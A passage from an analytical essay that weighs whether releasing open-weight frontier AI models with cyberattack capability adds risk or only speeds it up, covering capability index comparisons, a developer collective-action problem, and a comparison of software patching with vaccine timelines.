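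The early evidence for Lambert's view is weaker than he suggested. Epoch's index puts GLM-5.3 at 160 and the April version of Mythos at 165, so GLM-5.3 had not quite reached Mythos's level. A month is also too short to judge by, since the first known attack on a published flaw typically comes later than that. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test, but its weights came out only in November. If attacks on neglected organizations haven't clearly risen by mid-2027, Lambert's prediction will look much stronger.

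Even if he is right that a release mainly speeds things up, developers can draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose a company publishes a model two months before a rival would have published an equally capable one. Its release adds only two months of harm, but the rival can make the same excuse by pointing to the next developer, and so can everyone after that. Each release adds little risk, but together they make the capability permanently available to anyone who wants it. Uren thinks that keeping dangerous models away from criminals is an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing systems. He may be right, but a delay of even a few months helps a factory that can patch its systems during a shutdown in that time.

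### Comparison with biology

Patching software is usually faster than protecting a population from a disease. A browser maker can write a patch and deliver it to most users within weeks. The first Covid-19 vaccines were exceptionally fast, and they still took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to their first approvals in the West. The slowest cases are more alike, since HIV still has no vaccine and a discontinued router may never get a patch. The worst outcomes so far differ much more. The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. No cyberattack has come close to that toll, although a long failure of electricity and water across a large region could kill many people before engineers restored them.
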